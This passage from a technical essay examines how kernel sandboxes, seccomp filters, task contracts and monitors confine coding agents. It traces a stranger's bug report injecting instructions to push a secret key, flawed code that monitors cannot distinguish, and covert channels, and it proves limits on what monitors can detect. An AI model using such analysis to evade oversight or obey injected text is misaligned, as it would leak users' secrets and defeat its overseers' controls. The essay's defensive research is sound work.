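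An agent that reads untrusted text is in the same position. Suppose a stranger files a bug report on the project and includes a request to add the test key to the next commit. The stranger cannot read the key, but the agent can. If the agent obeys, the kernel checks whether the agent's process may read a project file and connect to the code host, and it allows both. The stranger does not appear in $d(s, o, a)$, because the subject is the process that makes the request, regardless of who prompted it.

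Hardy's remedy was to tie each use of authority to the party who supplied it. The compiler would have opened the debugging file with the user's rights and the statistics file with its own. This works for a compiler because the file name arrives as a separate argument with an obvious source. An agent's harness combines the user's request, the bug report and the contents of the project into the model's input. The resulting tool call may depend on all of them, and nobody has a reliable way to tell which part of it came from the stranger who wrote the bug report.

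Thoughtworks' *So, you want to run OpenClaw?* gives email as the clearest everyday example. An email account contains private information and text from strangers, and it can send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Thoughtworks concludes that no sandbox removes the trade-off, because setting one up means choosing what the agent may access and what the user is prepared to lose. The coding agent has the same combination. The test key is private, the bug reports contain text from strangers, and the agent can send data out through the code host.

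### Least privilege, one task at a time

The traditional reply is the principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the access its job requires so that a confused deputy can't do much damage. This is fairly easy to apply to a compiler, which does the same job every day, but a coding agent might fix a test, update some libraries and explain a function all in one day. Only the library update needs the package registry, and the explanation needs no network access.

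If $T_q$ is the set of actions that task $q$ requires, a fixed policy that lets the agent do all its jobs has to satisfy

$$P \supseteq \bigcup_q T_q$$

and during any one task everything in $P$ outside $T_q$ is surplus. The more useful the agent, the larger the surplus. The obvious improvement is to write a new policy for each task, but somebody has to write it, in a language that can express what they want. Brooker (2026) argues that most existing authorization systems are too inflexible for agents and do not combine well across tools. He was introducing his employer's alternative, though the difficulty is real enough.

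*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to define privilege escalation. Under its definition, an agent escalates its privileges whenever it takes an action $\tau \notin T_q$, where $T_q$ is the minimal set of actions for the user's request. An action includes its arguments, so the definition is very broad. It would cover pushing a commit that contains a secret or writing a flawed login check, since neither is the minimal way to do what the user asked. But Ji and colleagues acknowledge that only an "oracle" could specify $T_q$, and that in practice it is often unknown.

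SEAGENT enforces more modest controls, on tool calls and messages between agents, well above the kernel. An administrator labels each agent, tool and database with security attributes, such as sensitivity. SEAGENT builds a graph of what has passed between them and compares its paths with a set of rules. When a path matches a rule, that rule determines whether SEAGENT blocks the call, asks the user or allows it. A memory component keeps track of earlier exchanges, so the check includes instructions that arrived several rounds ago.

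In a smart home, for example, a guest can leave messages for the owner, whose agent can read them and open the front door. If a guest's request enters the agent's instructions, it could still cause the agent to open the door, even when the model has been trained to resist injections. Under SEAGENT's approach, a rule about paths from a guest's text to the door can prevent this without any need to judge how persuasive the text is.

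Ji and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0% against SEAGENT on two collections of attacks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. On ordinary single-agent tasks, SEAGENT matched the success rate of an unprotected agent, while an earlier system, IsolateGPT, lost up to 34% and wrongly flagged up to 20% of harmless tasks that used several tools. On tasks shared between several agents, SEAGENT raised success by up to 10.7%, cut the amount of text the models processed by more than 38% and left the running time about the same. Such gains are unusual for a security layer, and the most likely explanation is that SEAGENT's memory component gave the models less irrelevant text to read.

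These results are excellent, but they probably overstate how well the method would work for coding agents. In a smart home, separate tools read a guest's message and open the door, and few legitimate tasks connect the two. A coding agent reads text from strangers and pushes to the code host in a large share of its tasks. A rule against doing both would constantly interrupt the agent, while a rule that allowed both would also let the stolen key through. Ji and colleagues also assume that agents exceed their task only when hostile input prompts them to, so their threat model excludes a model that misbehaves without such input.

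### Human-authorized contracts in the kernel

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ContractWarden*, bring task-specific rules back down to the operating system. Before each task, a person confirms a contract that gives every listed file or directory one of three settings:

- "Allow" adds no restriction.
- "Deny" blocks access to the file.
- "No_egress" lets a process read the file, but the process then loses its access to the network.

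A model may suggest the settings, but each one takes effect only after the person confirms it. ContractWarden then creates the task's first process and holds it until the contract is in place, so that no untrusted code runs before then. It enforces the contract with eBPF, a Linux facility that runs checked programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. Here the programs are attached to LSM hooks. The no_egress restriction spreads from a process to its children and to the files it writes, which is a form of data tracking.

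Cui and colleagues ran 19 security tests 30 times each, and ContractWarden passed all 570 runs. After reading a restricted file, for example, a process could no longer send data over a connection it had opened beforehand. This is strong evidence that the mechanism enforces a contract on the paths it covers. But the tests used prepared programs rather than an AI agent, so they don't measure how many tasks an agent would complete under a contract.

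The delay ContractWarden adds looks tolerable. Programs that did little except open and read files took about 12 to 13% longer in a virtual machine. They took 36 to 62% longer when run directly on a fast computer, where a fixed delay is a larger share of a shorter run. In a separate measurement, opening, reading and closing a file a million times took roughly a quarter of a second longer. At that rate, the 28,167 decisions in Joos and Pradel's average bug-fixing task would add under a hundredth of a second. The user will take far longer to confirm the contract, but Cui and colleagues did not measure that time. They also say that ContractWarden does not establish that the user chose well and does not protect files missing from the list.

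In the coding agent's act B, a rule that blocks access to the credentials file applies to any program that tries to open it, including a script the agent has just written. This closes the gap left by command-line monitoring. SELinux, AppArmor and Landlock deny access to the file by default, while ContractWarden denies it only if someone has listed the file. In act A, network rules supplement the check on program starts by limiting a script that imitates the forbidden scanner to the destinations the policy allows.

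SELinux, AppArmor and Landlock do not stop Act C, because the agent needs every operation in it. ContractWarden could stop it if the user marked the test settings no_egress. The tests would still run, but every process that read the settings would lose network access, and the files it wrote would pass the restriction on to any process that read them. Once git had read any of these files it could no longer push, so the restriction would block delivery of a legitimate bug fix as well as a commit containing the key.

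Some secrets are better kept out of the agent's reach altogether. Willison describes a hosted sandbox in which the agent's code receives a placeholder, and a proxy substitutes the real key in requests to an approved host. Pushing the placeholder to the code host would not reveal the key. This works when the tests send the key to an outside service, but not when they use it on the machine itself, for instance to decrypt a file. It also protects only secrets that someone has identified beforehand, and a project may contain other text its owner would not want to publish.

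Only a contract that forbids the task would prevent Act D. NVIDIA's guidance expressly leaves users to deal with manipulated output from AI tools, and an access policy can do little else.

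## System-call filters and the arguments they can read

SELinux, AppArmor and Landlock check access after the kernel has worked out which file a process is trying to access. A seccomp filter runs earlier, right after a process makes a system call and before the kernel looks anything up. This keeps the filter simple and fast but gives it very little information on which to base a decision.

### What a filter receives and returns

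A seccomp filter is a short program in the instruction language of the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), which its designers built for sorting network packets. It can load a number, compare it with another, jump to a later instruction and return a verdict. According to Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)*, the filter works on a read-only record with these fields:

```
call number            4 bytes
architecture           4 bytes
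instruction pointer    8 bytes
arguments 0 to 5       8 bytes each
```

The filter receives 64 bytes of data about each system call: the call number, the processor architecture, the instruction pointer and six arguments. The call number identifies the system call, but the numbering varies between architectures, so a filter should check the architecture too. The instruction pointer is the address of the instruction that made the call. The arguments are the raw values that the process put in the processor's registers. The filter keeps no state between calls, so it can't enforce a rule such as "no connections after reading the test key".

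It returns one of eight verdicts, listed here from highest to lowest precedence:

| Verdict | What the kernel does |
|---|---|
| Kill process | Ends the whole process without running the call |
| Kill thread | Ends only the thread that made the call |
| Trap | Skips the call and sends the thread a signal |
| Error | Skips the call and returns an error number that the filter chose |
| User notification | Holds the call and passes it to a supervising process |
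| Trace | Passes the call to an attached tracing program, or fails if there is none |
| Log | Runs the call and logs it |
| Allow | Runs the call |

A process can have several filters. The kernel runs them all and applies the result with the highest precedence, so adding a filter can never allow a call that another filter refuses. Child processes inherit their parent's filters and keep them when they start a new program. A filter that a harness puts on the agent's shell therefore also applies to any script the agent writes and runs from that shell.

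The kernel cannot log an "allow" verdict, so a permitted execution leaves nothing in the seccomp log under a filter that only allows or refuses calls. An administrator could use the "log" verdict instead, but *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, recommends it mainly to developers who want to learn which calls their program needs.

### Pointers, and two versions of a login check

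Some arguments contain all the information a filter has to check. For example, when a program creates a network socket, one argument is a number for the type of network, and a filter can refuse the internet types. But many arguments are pointers, which are addresses in the process's memory where the kernel will find the information. A program that opens a file passes the address of the file's name, and one that opens a connection passes the address of a small structure containing the destination.

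A seccomp filter can read the numbers passed to a system call, but it can't follow a pointer to data in memory. It can stop a process from opening any file for writing, because the mode is a number. The file's path is passed as a pointer, so the filter can't distinguish the project's login module from the cloud credentials. The address for a connection is also passed as a pointer, so the filter can block all connections but can't make an exception for the code host.

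System-call filters examine only the argument values themselves, not the memory they point to, in order to avoid a time-of-check-to-time-of-use race. If a filter read a file name from memory, another thread in the process might change the name before the kernel used it, and the kernel would then open a file that the filter had not checked.

The restriction matters most for act D. A program saves text with the call write(fd, buffer, length), where fd is the number of an open file, buffer is the address of the text and length is its size in bytes. Suppose passwords expire after 365 days, and the agent saves this function, which accepts a login if the password matches and is recent enough:

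```
def may_log_in(match, age):
    return match and age < 365
```

In a second run it saves a flawed version that accepts passwords almost three years old:

```
def may_log_in(match, age):
    return match and age < 999
```

Each version is 59 bytes long. On an ordinary 64-bit PC the filter would receive something like this, with made-up but realistic addresses:

| Field | Correct version | Flawed version |
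|---|---|---|
| Call number | 1 (write) | 1 (write) |
| Architecture | 0xC000003E | 0xC000003E |
| Instruction pointer | 0x7F3A1C0E2A77 | 0x7F3A1C0E2A77 |
| Argument 0: open file | 3 | 3 |
| Argument 1: address of the text | 0x55D0C8A41E60 | 0x55D0C8A41E60 |
| Argument 2: length | 59 | 59 |
| Arguments 3 to 5 | Unused | Unused |

The two records are identical, so any filter must return the same verdict for both versions.

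The addresses would normally differ between runs because Linux randomises where programs sit in memory, but this difference is unrelated to the text. If the flawed function were longer, argument 2 would change, but to use that change, the filter's author would have to know the length of the correct code before the agent wrote it.

The filter could block write entirely, but hardly any program would then be useful. In an example from the man-pages, the command whoami starts normally under such a filter but cannot print its answer. Even seccomp's original strict mode, which permits only four system calls, allows write.

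### Reducing the kernel's exposed surface

The Linux kernel documentation states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox". A filter is meant to reduce the amount of kernel code that a process can reach. Every process can make hundreds of different system calls, many of which it never uses. If one of these unused calls has a bug, an attacker who takes over the process can exploit it to attack the kernel, unless a filter blocks the call.

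*Automating Seccomp Filter Generation for Linux Applications* (Canella, Werner and colleagues, 2020) measured how far this reduction could go. Its tool, Chestnut, analyses a program's source code or compiled form to find the instructions that make system calls and work out each call's number. Most programs link to the standard C library, which contains almost every call, so a complete list would be useless. Chestnut maps which functions can call which others and keeps only the system calls the program could reach. An optional final step runs the program and corrects the list.

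The study is now six years old and used Linux 5.0, which had 349 system calls. Across 18 programs, Chestnut blocked an average of 302 calls (86.5%) when it analysed source code and 288 (82.5%) when it analysed compiled programs. From source code, it allowed 3 system calls for "true" (a command that only reports success), 82 for git and 105 for the web server Nginx. A server running the filtered Nginx handled about 100,000 requests over six months without attempting a blocked call.

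Canella and colleagues then checked the filters against 175 known kernel vulnerabilities that attackers could trigger through system calls. The source-based filters fully blocked about 84% of them for the small utilities, but only 38% for the larger applications and 34% for git. The exact percentages may not hold for current kernels, but programs that do more will probably still get less protection, because they need more system calls and each allowed call exposes some kernel code.

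A "user-space kernel" such as gVisor can reduce exposure further. It is an ordinary program that handles most of a process's system calls itself, so few reach the real kernel. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawLess*, built an agent sandbox on this principle. They count one published vulnerability in gVisor over ten years, against 37 for standard Docker containers, which share the host's kernel. Some of that gap may exist because Docker is more widely used, so more people look for flaws in it.

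### Why a coding agent needs so many calls

Chestnut's tests on git show problems that arise when one program starts another. Git's diff and log commands needed wider filters because they made calls that their parent process's filter blocked. Chestnut also couldn't stop git from starting other programs, because some git commands use them to display output.

A coding agent poses the same difficulty on a much larger scale, because the filter on its shell must allow every call that any compiler, package manager or test runner might need. These programs do much of the agent's work. *TraceLab* (2026) examined recorded sessions of coding agents and reports that command execution was the most common tool for both Claude and Codex, ahead of reading and editing files. The harness can detect that the agent is about to run a command, but the set of possible commands is practically unlimited.

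Automatic analysis is not much help, because Chestnut needs a program that already exists, and the agent writes its scripts after the filter is in place. Lu and colleagues consider it infeasible to analyse an agent's behaviour in advance, because the model's output varies. An administrator could analyse the Python interpreter instead, but scripts can make the interpreter perform so many different operations that the resulting filter would be very permissive.

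A process cannot start with a narrow system-call filter and widen it as needed. *SYSPART* (2023) explains that blocked calls stay blocked because an attacker who took over the process could use the same mechanism to restore them. The harness can improve on this by running each command in a new process with its own filter, but somebody still has to know which calls each command needs.

People find it hard to work out which system calls to allow, even for small programs. In the usability study *Playing in the Sandbox* (2025), developers wrote filters for a simple watchdog script. Two of them relied on a log of the script's calls, and one of these had ChatGPT turn the log into a filter. Their filters allowed 15 calls that the script did not need, including one for starting other programs. Library updates can also change which calls a program makes. Version 2.26 of glibc, the most common C library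 on Linux, began using a different system call to open files, so a filter that allowed only the old one would break programs that had worked before.

Removing the surplus calls helps protect the kernel but would not affect acts C and D, which use only calls the agent needs. Canella and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still misuse the file operations a program requires. They also assume that the program is vulnerable but not malicious, and an agent that follows a stranger's instructions does not fit that assumption well.

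### Handing a call to a supervisor

Since version 5.0, Linux has offered a way to examine a call more closely. A filter can return the "user notification" verdict, which hands the decision to a supervisor, a separate process outside the kernel. Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* describes the exchange, which in outline goes as follows:

1. The confined process makes a system call, and the filter returns the notification verdict.
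2. The kernel holds the call. It sends the supervisor the same 64-byte record that the filter received, together with the ID of the thread and an identifier for the notification.
3. If the supervisor has sufficient privileges, it can read the process's memory at the addresses in the record. It can now obtain the file name, the destination or the text being written.
4. The supervisor either tells the kernel to run the call as the process made it, or performs an action itself and supplies a result for the kernel to return to the process.

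In the login example, a supervisor could read the 59 bytes and check whether they contained 365 or 999, but it would still need a way to determine which number was right.

Telling the kernel to continue brings back the race that filters avoid. The process can change its memory after the supervisor inspects it, and the kernel reads the arguments again when it runs the call. The supervisor may therefore approve one file name while the kernel opens another. For this reason, according to the man-pages, the mechanism "must not be used to make security policy decisions".

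The supervisor can avoid the race by performing the action on the process's behalf. It copies the argument into its own memory, checks the copy and uses that copy to carry out the operation, so a later change to the original has no effect. The man-pages include a demonstration in which a process asks to create a directory. When the path is under /tmp, the supervisor creates the directory itself and reports success to the process.

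The man-pages' warning is broader than it needs to be, because the race arises only when the kernel runs the original call. A supervisor that carries out every approved call itself, using its own copy of the arguments, could enforce a policy soundly. It would be difficult to write, because it would have to reproduce each call's behaviour correctly and cope with a process that abandons a call halfway through. It also could not handle execve this way, because execve replaces the program in whichever process calls it.

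### Sandlock's division of the work

Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, describe a sandbox that uses all of these mechanisms to confine the commands of coding agents. It runs on a developer's own machine without administrator rights. If Sandlock can decide a rule before the command starts, it gives the rule to the kernel, and it involves the supervisor only when a decision depends on what happens during the run:

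| Decision | How Sandlock enforces it |
|---|---|
| Which directories a command may read or write, and which ports it may use | Landlock rules in the kernel |
| Which system calls to refuse in every case | A seccomp filter |
| Whether a connection goes to an approved host | The supervisor checks a copy of the address and makes the connection itself |
| Whether to let a program start with certain arguments | The supervisor freezes every task that could change the arguments, then reads them |
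| Whether to keep a command's changes to files | The supervisor redirects the changes to a separate copy |

If Sandlock cannot enforce a rule without a race condition, it blocks the operation. For example, it does not start the program on systems where it cannot freeze the other tasks.

The supervisor can also tighten the policy during a run. For example, an application that uses Sandlock can register a function that withdraws network access once the agent has installed its packages and the test runner starts. Wang and Zheng treat a program's arguments only as a signal for such changes, because hostile code need not use a recognisable program name. The protection comes from the kernel and network rules that the function tightens.

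All this adds little time. Wang and Zheng ran the command echo 20 times, and Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the typical run, bringing it to about 6. Docker was roughly 44 times slower. An agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute would benefit from the difference. They also tested the database Redis with 100,000 requests per run. It handled 75,200 write requests a second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it. Under Docker, it ran at about 76% of normal speed.

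The Redis result is limited evidence of the supervisor's overhead, because the supervisor had little to do after Redis had opened its listening port. A separate test, in which two sandboxed programs exchanged short messages, put more load on the supervisor, and the typical round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. The extra 35 microseconds would be imperceptible next to a request to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second.

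The evidence that Sandlock enforces its rules is more limited. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as reading a file outside the permitted directories and connecting to a host not on the list, and all gave the correct result. Python, Node and the test runner pytest also worked without modification once they had access to their temporary directories. None of the tests used an AI agent that was trying to do harm. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel vulnerabilities from their threat model, and they still recommend a small virtual machine when one computer runs hostile programs from several customers.

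Sandlock could make act C somewhat harder. It can pass web traffic through a local proxy and restrict the URL path as well as the host, so the agent might be able to push only to its own team's project on the code host. For encrypted traffic, the agent's programs must first trust a certificate that lets the proxy decrypt their requests. But the proxy applies its rules to the headers of a request, and git sends files in the body, so the test key could still reach the team's shared copy.

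Another option is to split the task into stages with different permissions. The first stage could read the test settings but have no network access. It would pass its finished work to a second stage that has network access but cannot open the settings. Wang and Zheng note that Sandlock limits what each stage can do but does not control the content that passes between them. If the first stage includes the key in its finished work, the second will send the key out with it.

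For act D, the most useful feature is the separate copy of the files. The agent can edit the login check and run the tests there without changing the real project, and the application then keeps or discards the edits. This gives somebody time to notice the 999 before it reaches the project, but Sandlock cannot detect it on its own.

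## What can be inferred from a record without content

The correct login check and the flawed one gave the seccomp filter identical records, so the filter had to treat them alike. The same is true of any monitor that has only those records to go on. Let $\rho(r)$ be the record that a monitor receives about a run $r$, and let $m$ be the rule that turns a record into a verdict. If a harmful run $r$ and a harmless run $r'$ leave the same record, then

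$$\rho(r) = \rho(r') \implies m(\rho(r)) = m(\rho(r')).$$

The monitor flags both runs or neither, so it either raises a false alarm or misses the harm. This holds whether the rule $m$ is a short list of patterns or a very large language model. A monitor that decides partly at random might flag only one of the runs, but it would flag each with the same probability.

The record is everything the monitor receives over the whole run, including the order and timing of events. Two runs that write different code through identical system calls may still have records that differ elsewhere, for instance because one version has a flaw that makes it fail a test and the agent runs it again. Only some harmful runs will leave unusual records, so a monitor's value depends on how large that share is.

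### From single runs to error rates

Let $h(x)$ be the probability that a harmful run leaves record $x$, and $b(x)$ the probability that a harmless run does. A detector flags some set $A$ of records. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful runs it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless runs it flags. The difference between them is

$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = \sum_{x \in A} \big(h(x) - b(x)\big) \le \sum_{x:\,h(x) > b(x)} \big(h(x) - b(x)\big) = \text{TV}(h, b).$$

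The inequality holds because the sum is largest when $A$ contains exactly the records that are more common among harmful runs. The quantity on the right is the total variation distance (TV). It is 0 when harmful and harmless runs leave each record equally often, and 1 when they never leave the same record. A detector that makes random choices is an average of detectors that don't, so the bound applies to it too.

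Discarding detail cannot increase this distance. Suppose a monitor receives only the names of system calls, without their arguments. Any detector that uses the names would also work on the full record by ignoring the arguments, so the full record allows at least as large a gap between the two rates.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this reasoning to guardrails that check an agent's tool calls before they run. For a given rate of missed violations, no combination of rules that use the same information can get below a certain rate of wrongly blocked calls. Running several monitors that all read one log may therefore get an administrator closer to this limit, but not past it. Ray also points out that extra detail doesn't always help. The randomised memory addresses in a seccomp record are an example.

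### Forty per cent of harmful runs stand out

Suppose 40% of harmful runs leave a record that no harmless run leaves, perhaps because they start programs in a strange order. The other 60% leave the same records as harmless runs, in the same proportions. The distinctive records contribute 0.4 to the sum above, and every other record is more common among harmless runs, so TV is 0.4.

A detector can flag all the distinctive records without a single false alarm. To catch more than 40%, it has to start flagging ordinary-looking records, and it will then flag the same share of the remaining harmful runs as of the harmless ones:

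$$\text{TPR} = 0.4 + 0.6 \times \text{FPR}.$$

At a 1% false positive rate, the best possible detector catches 40.6% of harmful runs, slightly below the general bound of 41%. Allowing these false positives isn't worthwhile, because compared with allowing none, the detector would catch only six more harmful runs in 1,000, while someone would have to review 100 harmless runs in 10,000.

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful run above a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. In this example the detector ranks 40% of harmful runs above every harmless run and does no better than chance on the rest, so its AUROC is at most $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.70$.

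A general ceiling follows from the fact that TPR can't exceed either FPR + TV or 1. *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023) derives it by integrating over every false positive rate $x$ from 0 to 1:

$$\text{AUROC} \le \int_0^1 \min(x + \text{TV},\, 1)\, dx = \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}.$$

With TV at 0.4, the formula gives an AUROC ceiling of 0.82, but the best achievable here is 0.70. Reaching 0.82 would require 40% of harmless runs to leave records that no harmful run leaves, so that the detector could rank them last. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves that the ceiling holds for any two distributions and that some pairs reach it. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) treats the formula as the best detector's actual AUROC, which this example contradicts.

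The best detector's AUROC also has a lower bound of $1/2 + \text{TV}/2$, which a detector can reach by flagging every record that is more common among harmful runs than harmless ones. At a total variation distance of 0.4, the best detector therefore always scores between 0.70 and 0.82.

The detector with the higher AUROC can be the worse choice. If the scores of harmful and harmless runs follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.82 catches only about 15% of harmful runs at a 1% false positive rate. The detector in the example has an AUROC of 0.70 but catches more than twice as many. Ray makes the same criticism of AUROC and asks developers to report error rates at the threshold they intend to use. Catching 90% of harmful runs at a 1% false positive rate would require a distance of at least 0.89, meaning that harmful and harmless runs rarely leave similar records.

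### Rules that a monitor can enforce by halting

A monitor that can stop a program needs a rule for when to stop it. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which rules a monitor can enforce if it follows one run step by step and can intervene only by halting it. The analysis covers reference monitors, firewalls and most other operating-system controls.

Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do next or what it would have done in other circumstances, so its rule must apply to each run separately. The rule can't allow a bad step on the grounds that a later one might correct it, because the program could stop before then. Every bad run must also become recognisable as bad after a finite number of steps, or the monitor would never act on it.

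Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. If $\Gamma$ is the set of acceptable runs, then for every run $\sigma$

$$\sigma \notin \Gamma \implies \exists i\ \forall \tau:\ \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin \Gamma.$$

Here $\sigma[..i]$ is the run up to step $i$, and $\tau$ is any continuation. In words, every unacceptable run contains a point after which no continuation could make it acceptable.

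A safety property, such as "the agent never opens the cloud credentials", has a clear moment of violation. "The agent eventually answers every request" is not a safety property, because at any moment the answer could still come later. A monitor can't enforce every safety property. If the property is "nobody waits longer than ten seconds", halting the program doesn't prevent the wait from passing ten seconds.

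In Schneider's best-known example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. It moves from the first to the second when the program reads a file, and in the second it halts the program if it tries to send a message. A seccomp filter cannot keep even two states. *VIGIL* (2026) applies Schneider's analysis to AI agents, treating the sequence of tool calls as the run.

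The rule "never push the test key", which act C breaks, is also a safety property, because no later step can undo the disclosure once the key is on the code host. The difficulty with act C therefore comes from the steps the monitor receives, not from the fact that it can only halt. If a step consists of "git connected to the code host", the monitor cannot apply a rule about what git sent. Schneider warns of a similar problem with his own example, which works only if the designers have identified every way the program could send a message.

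Ray separates these two difficulties by assuming that something outside the monitor correctly answers certain yes-or-no questions for it. Given those answers, a monitor can enforce a suitable safety property exactly. Some answers are easy to obtain. For a payment assistant, simple arithmetic can determine whether today's transfers to one person exceed a limit. Deciding whether an email contains personal information takes judgement, and any system that does it will make mistakes. Judging Act D requires answering a question of this second kind, such as whether an edit to a login check lets in people whose passwords have expired.

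### Monitors that edit a run

A monitor can respond less drastically than by halting the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, describe monitors that can suppress an action and let the program continue, or insert an action that the program did not request. An edit automaton can do both. They judge it by soundness, which means that whatever gets through obeys the rule, and transparency, which means that the monitor doesn't change the meaning of a run that already obeyed it.

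These extra powers let a monitor enforce more rules. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, prove that edit automata can enforce every safety property and some rules that are not safety properties. Ray's example is a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton suppresses the payment and performs both actions only once the confirmation arrives. A monitor that must allow or block each action immediately cannot enforce this rule transparently, because it cannot recall a payment it has let through.

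Sandlock similarly holds back edits in a separate copy of the project. This works less well when the program needs a result before it can continue, such as when an agent has to receive a package it is installing. For such interactive programs, Ligatti and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which the monitor must let each action of a valid run through before it considers the next.

An edit automaton still needs to recognise a bad push, and holding the push back adds nothing to the record itself.

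### Why secrecy depends on runs that did not happen

Some rules cannot be checked against a single run even when the record is complete. Noninterference is the main example. It requires that secret inputs have no effect on what a member of the public can observe. Consider two programs that each receive a secret bit and print a public one:

| Program | Output when the secret is 0 | Output when the secret is 1 |
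|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0 | 1 |
| Constant | 1 | 1 |

Suppose one program copies a secret to its output and another always outputs 1. Only the first reveals the secret. If a monitor observes a run in which the secret and the output are both 1, either program could have produced it. Even if the monitor recorded every instruction the processor executed, the input and output would not show whether a different secret would have produced a different output. Answering that requires knowing about another run or analysing the program's code.

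Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, express the point formally, using a version of noninterference by John McLean. Let $T$ be the set of runs a system can produce. McLean's condition is

$$\forall t_1, t_2 \in T\ \exists t_3 \in T:\ \text{secret}(t_3) = \text{secret}(t_1)\ \wedge\ \text{public}(t_3) = \text{public}(t_2).$$

To prevent anyone from inferring a program's secret input from its public behaviour, every possible secret input must be compatible with every possible public behaviour. A program that copies its secret input to its public output fails this requirement because it has a run with secret 0 and a run with output 1, but no run with both. Clarkson and Schneider call this kind of requirement, which applies to a whole set of runs, a hyperproperty.

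Halting extra runs never breaks a safety property, because it only removes chances for the bad thing to happen, but it can break noninterference. A third program, which prints a random bit and ignores the secret, leaks nothing. If a monitor halted every run in which the printed bit differed from the secret, the remaining runs would be exactly those of the copier. Clarkson and Schneider use a similar example to show that restricting a secure system can make it insecure.

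A monitor can overcome the limits of examining a single run by comparing several. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys methods for doing this. A harness might give the coding agent the same task twice with different test keys and compare what it pushes. However, a language model's output often varies even when the task and key are the same, so two different commits would not prove a leak. Strict noninterference would also forbid some ordinary work. For example, if the tests pass only with a valid key, reporting that they passed reveals that the key is valid.

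### The confinement problem

Such rules are attractive when a customer gives private data to a service program that somebody else wrote and wants to be sure the program won't pass the data on. Butler Lampson described this situation in 1973 and called it the confinement problem. Hempel and colleagues use "confinement" to refer to an agent's effects rather than to information.

A service might leak data through a channel meant for communication, such as a file or the bill it sends for its work. It might also use a covert channel, one that nobody designed to carry information. For example, programs on one computer share a processor, so one program's workload can affect how fast another runs. If the workload depends on a secret, the second program's speed can reveal something about that secret. Whether a program finishes can also carry information, and Clarkson and Schneider note that one published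 definition of noninterference deliberately tolerates leaks of this kind. A list of permitted files and hosts cannot rule out covert channels, because they carry information through side effects of permitted operations.

The coding agent has little need for a covert channel while it can write to the code host. Act C resembles Lampson's bill because the agent has to deliver something, and the delivery can contain more than it should. Covert channels matter more once an administrator has closed the ordinary ones, but they usually carry much less data.

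### Stricter rules and the work they block

A monitor that follows one run cannot enforce noninterference exactly, but it can enforce a stricter rule. Schneider notes that execution monitors that claim to prevent information flow actually do this. For example, the rule that a process may not use the network after it has read a secret is a safety property, so the two-state monitor can enforce it. A process that sends something under this rule has not yet read the secret, so what it sends can't depend on the secret, provided the monitor covers every way of reading and sending and no covert channel is open. The no_egress setting in ContractWarden follows this approach, and *Tether* (2026) lets developers prove that an agent's policy satisfies a rule of this kind.

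Ligatti and colleagues call enforcement "conservative" when it is sound but need not be transparent. Conservative enforcement doesn't have to allow any useful work, so a monitor that blocks every action conservatively enforces any property that a run with no actions satisfies, including noninterference. For the coding agent, conservative enforcement could come close to blocking all useful work, since a no_egress setting on the test key would block finished bug fixes as well as act C.

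In the earlier example, catching every harmful run requires $0.4 + 0.6 \times \text{FPR} = 1$, so the false positive rate must also be 100%. In the more favourable case, where 40% of harmless runs leave records that no harmful run leaves, the monitor could let those runs through and block only the other 60% of harmless runs. Ray proves more generally that if harmful actions can produce every kind of evidence that harmless ones do, a monitor that never misses harm has to block everything.

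Ray also measured the cost of strictness with a small language-model agent on tasks from AgentDojo. The agent ran 949 episodes under each condition, and a second model decided whether to allow each tool call:

| Monitor | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 45 | 25.4% |
| Lenient | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| Strict | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The strict monitor prevented most of the attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. The lenient monitor interfered very little with the agent's work, but its effect on attacks was small enough to be chance. The monitors had access to readable tool calls as well as kernel events. The agent failed about three quarters of its tasks even without a monitor, so the results are weak evidence of how much performance a stronger agent would lose to monitoring.

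### How the limits move

These limits apply to a particular record and set of tasks, and a small addition to the record can change them substantially. Ray took 123 tool calls from AgentDojo and made two versions of each, with the same action and instruction. In one version the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from untrusted text that a tool had returned. A monitor given only the action can do no better than chance, because the action is the same in both versions. When Ray added the source of the instruction, a model with 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorised version as more suspicious 96.7% of the time. The rate was 56.1% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 50% for a 0.5-billion-parameter model, so the benefit depended on the monitor's ability to use the extra information.

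Repetition can also help. If the harmful agent in the 40% example made $n$ independent attempts, the chance of at least one distinctive record would be $1 - 0.6^n$, or about 92% after five attempts. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* proves more generally that any difference between two distributions, however slight, becomes easy to detect with enough independent samples. But the thousands of system calls in one bug fix depend heavily on one another, so they don't count as independent samples. Repeating the same undetectable edit doesn't help the monitor either, and if the distance between the two distributions is zero, it stays at zero however many samples the monitor collects.

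How much a strict rule interferes with an agent's work depends on the agent's tasks. An agent that only explains code can lose network access after reading a secret and still do its whole job. On a machine where agents only explain code, a connection to the code host would by itself be strong evidence of trouble, but the same connection from an agent that fixes bugs is not.

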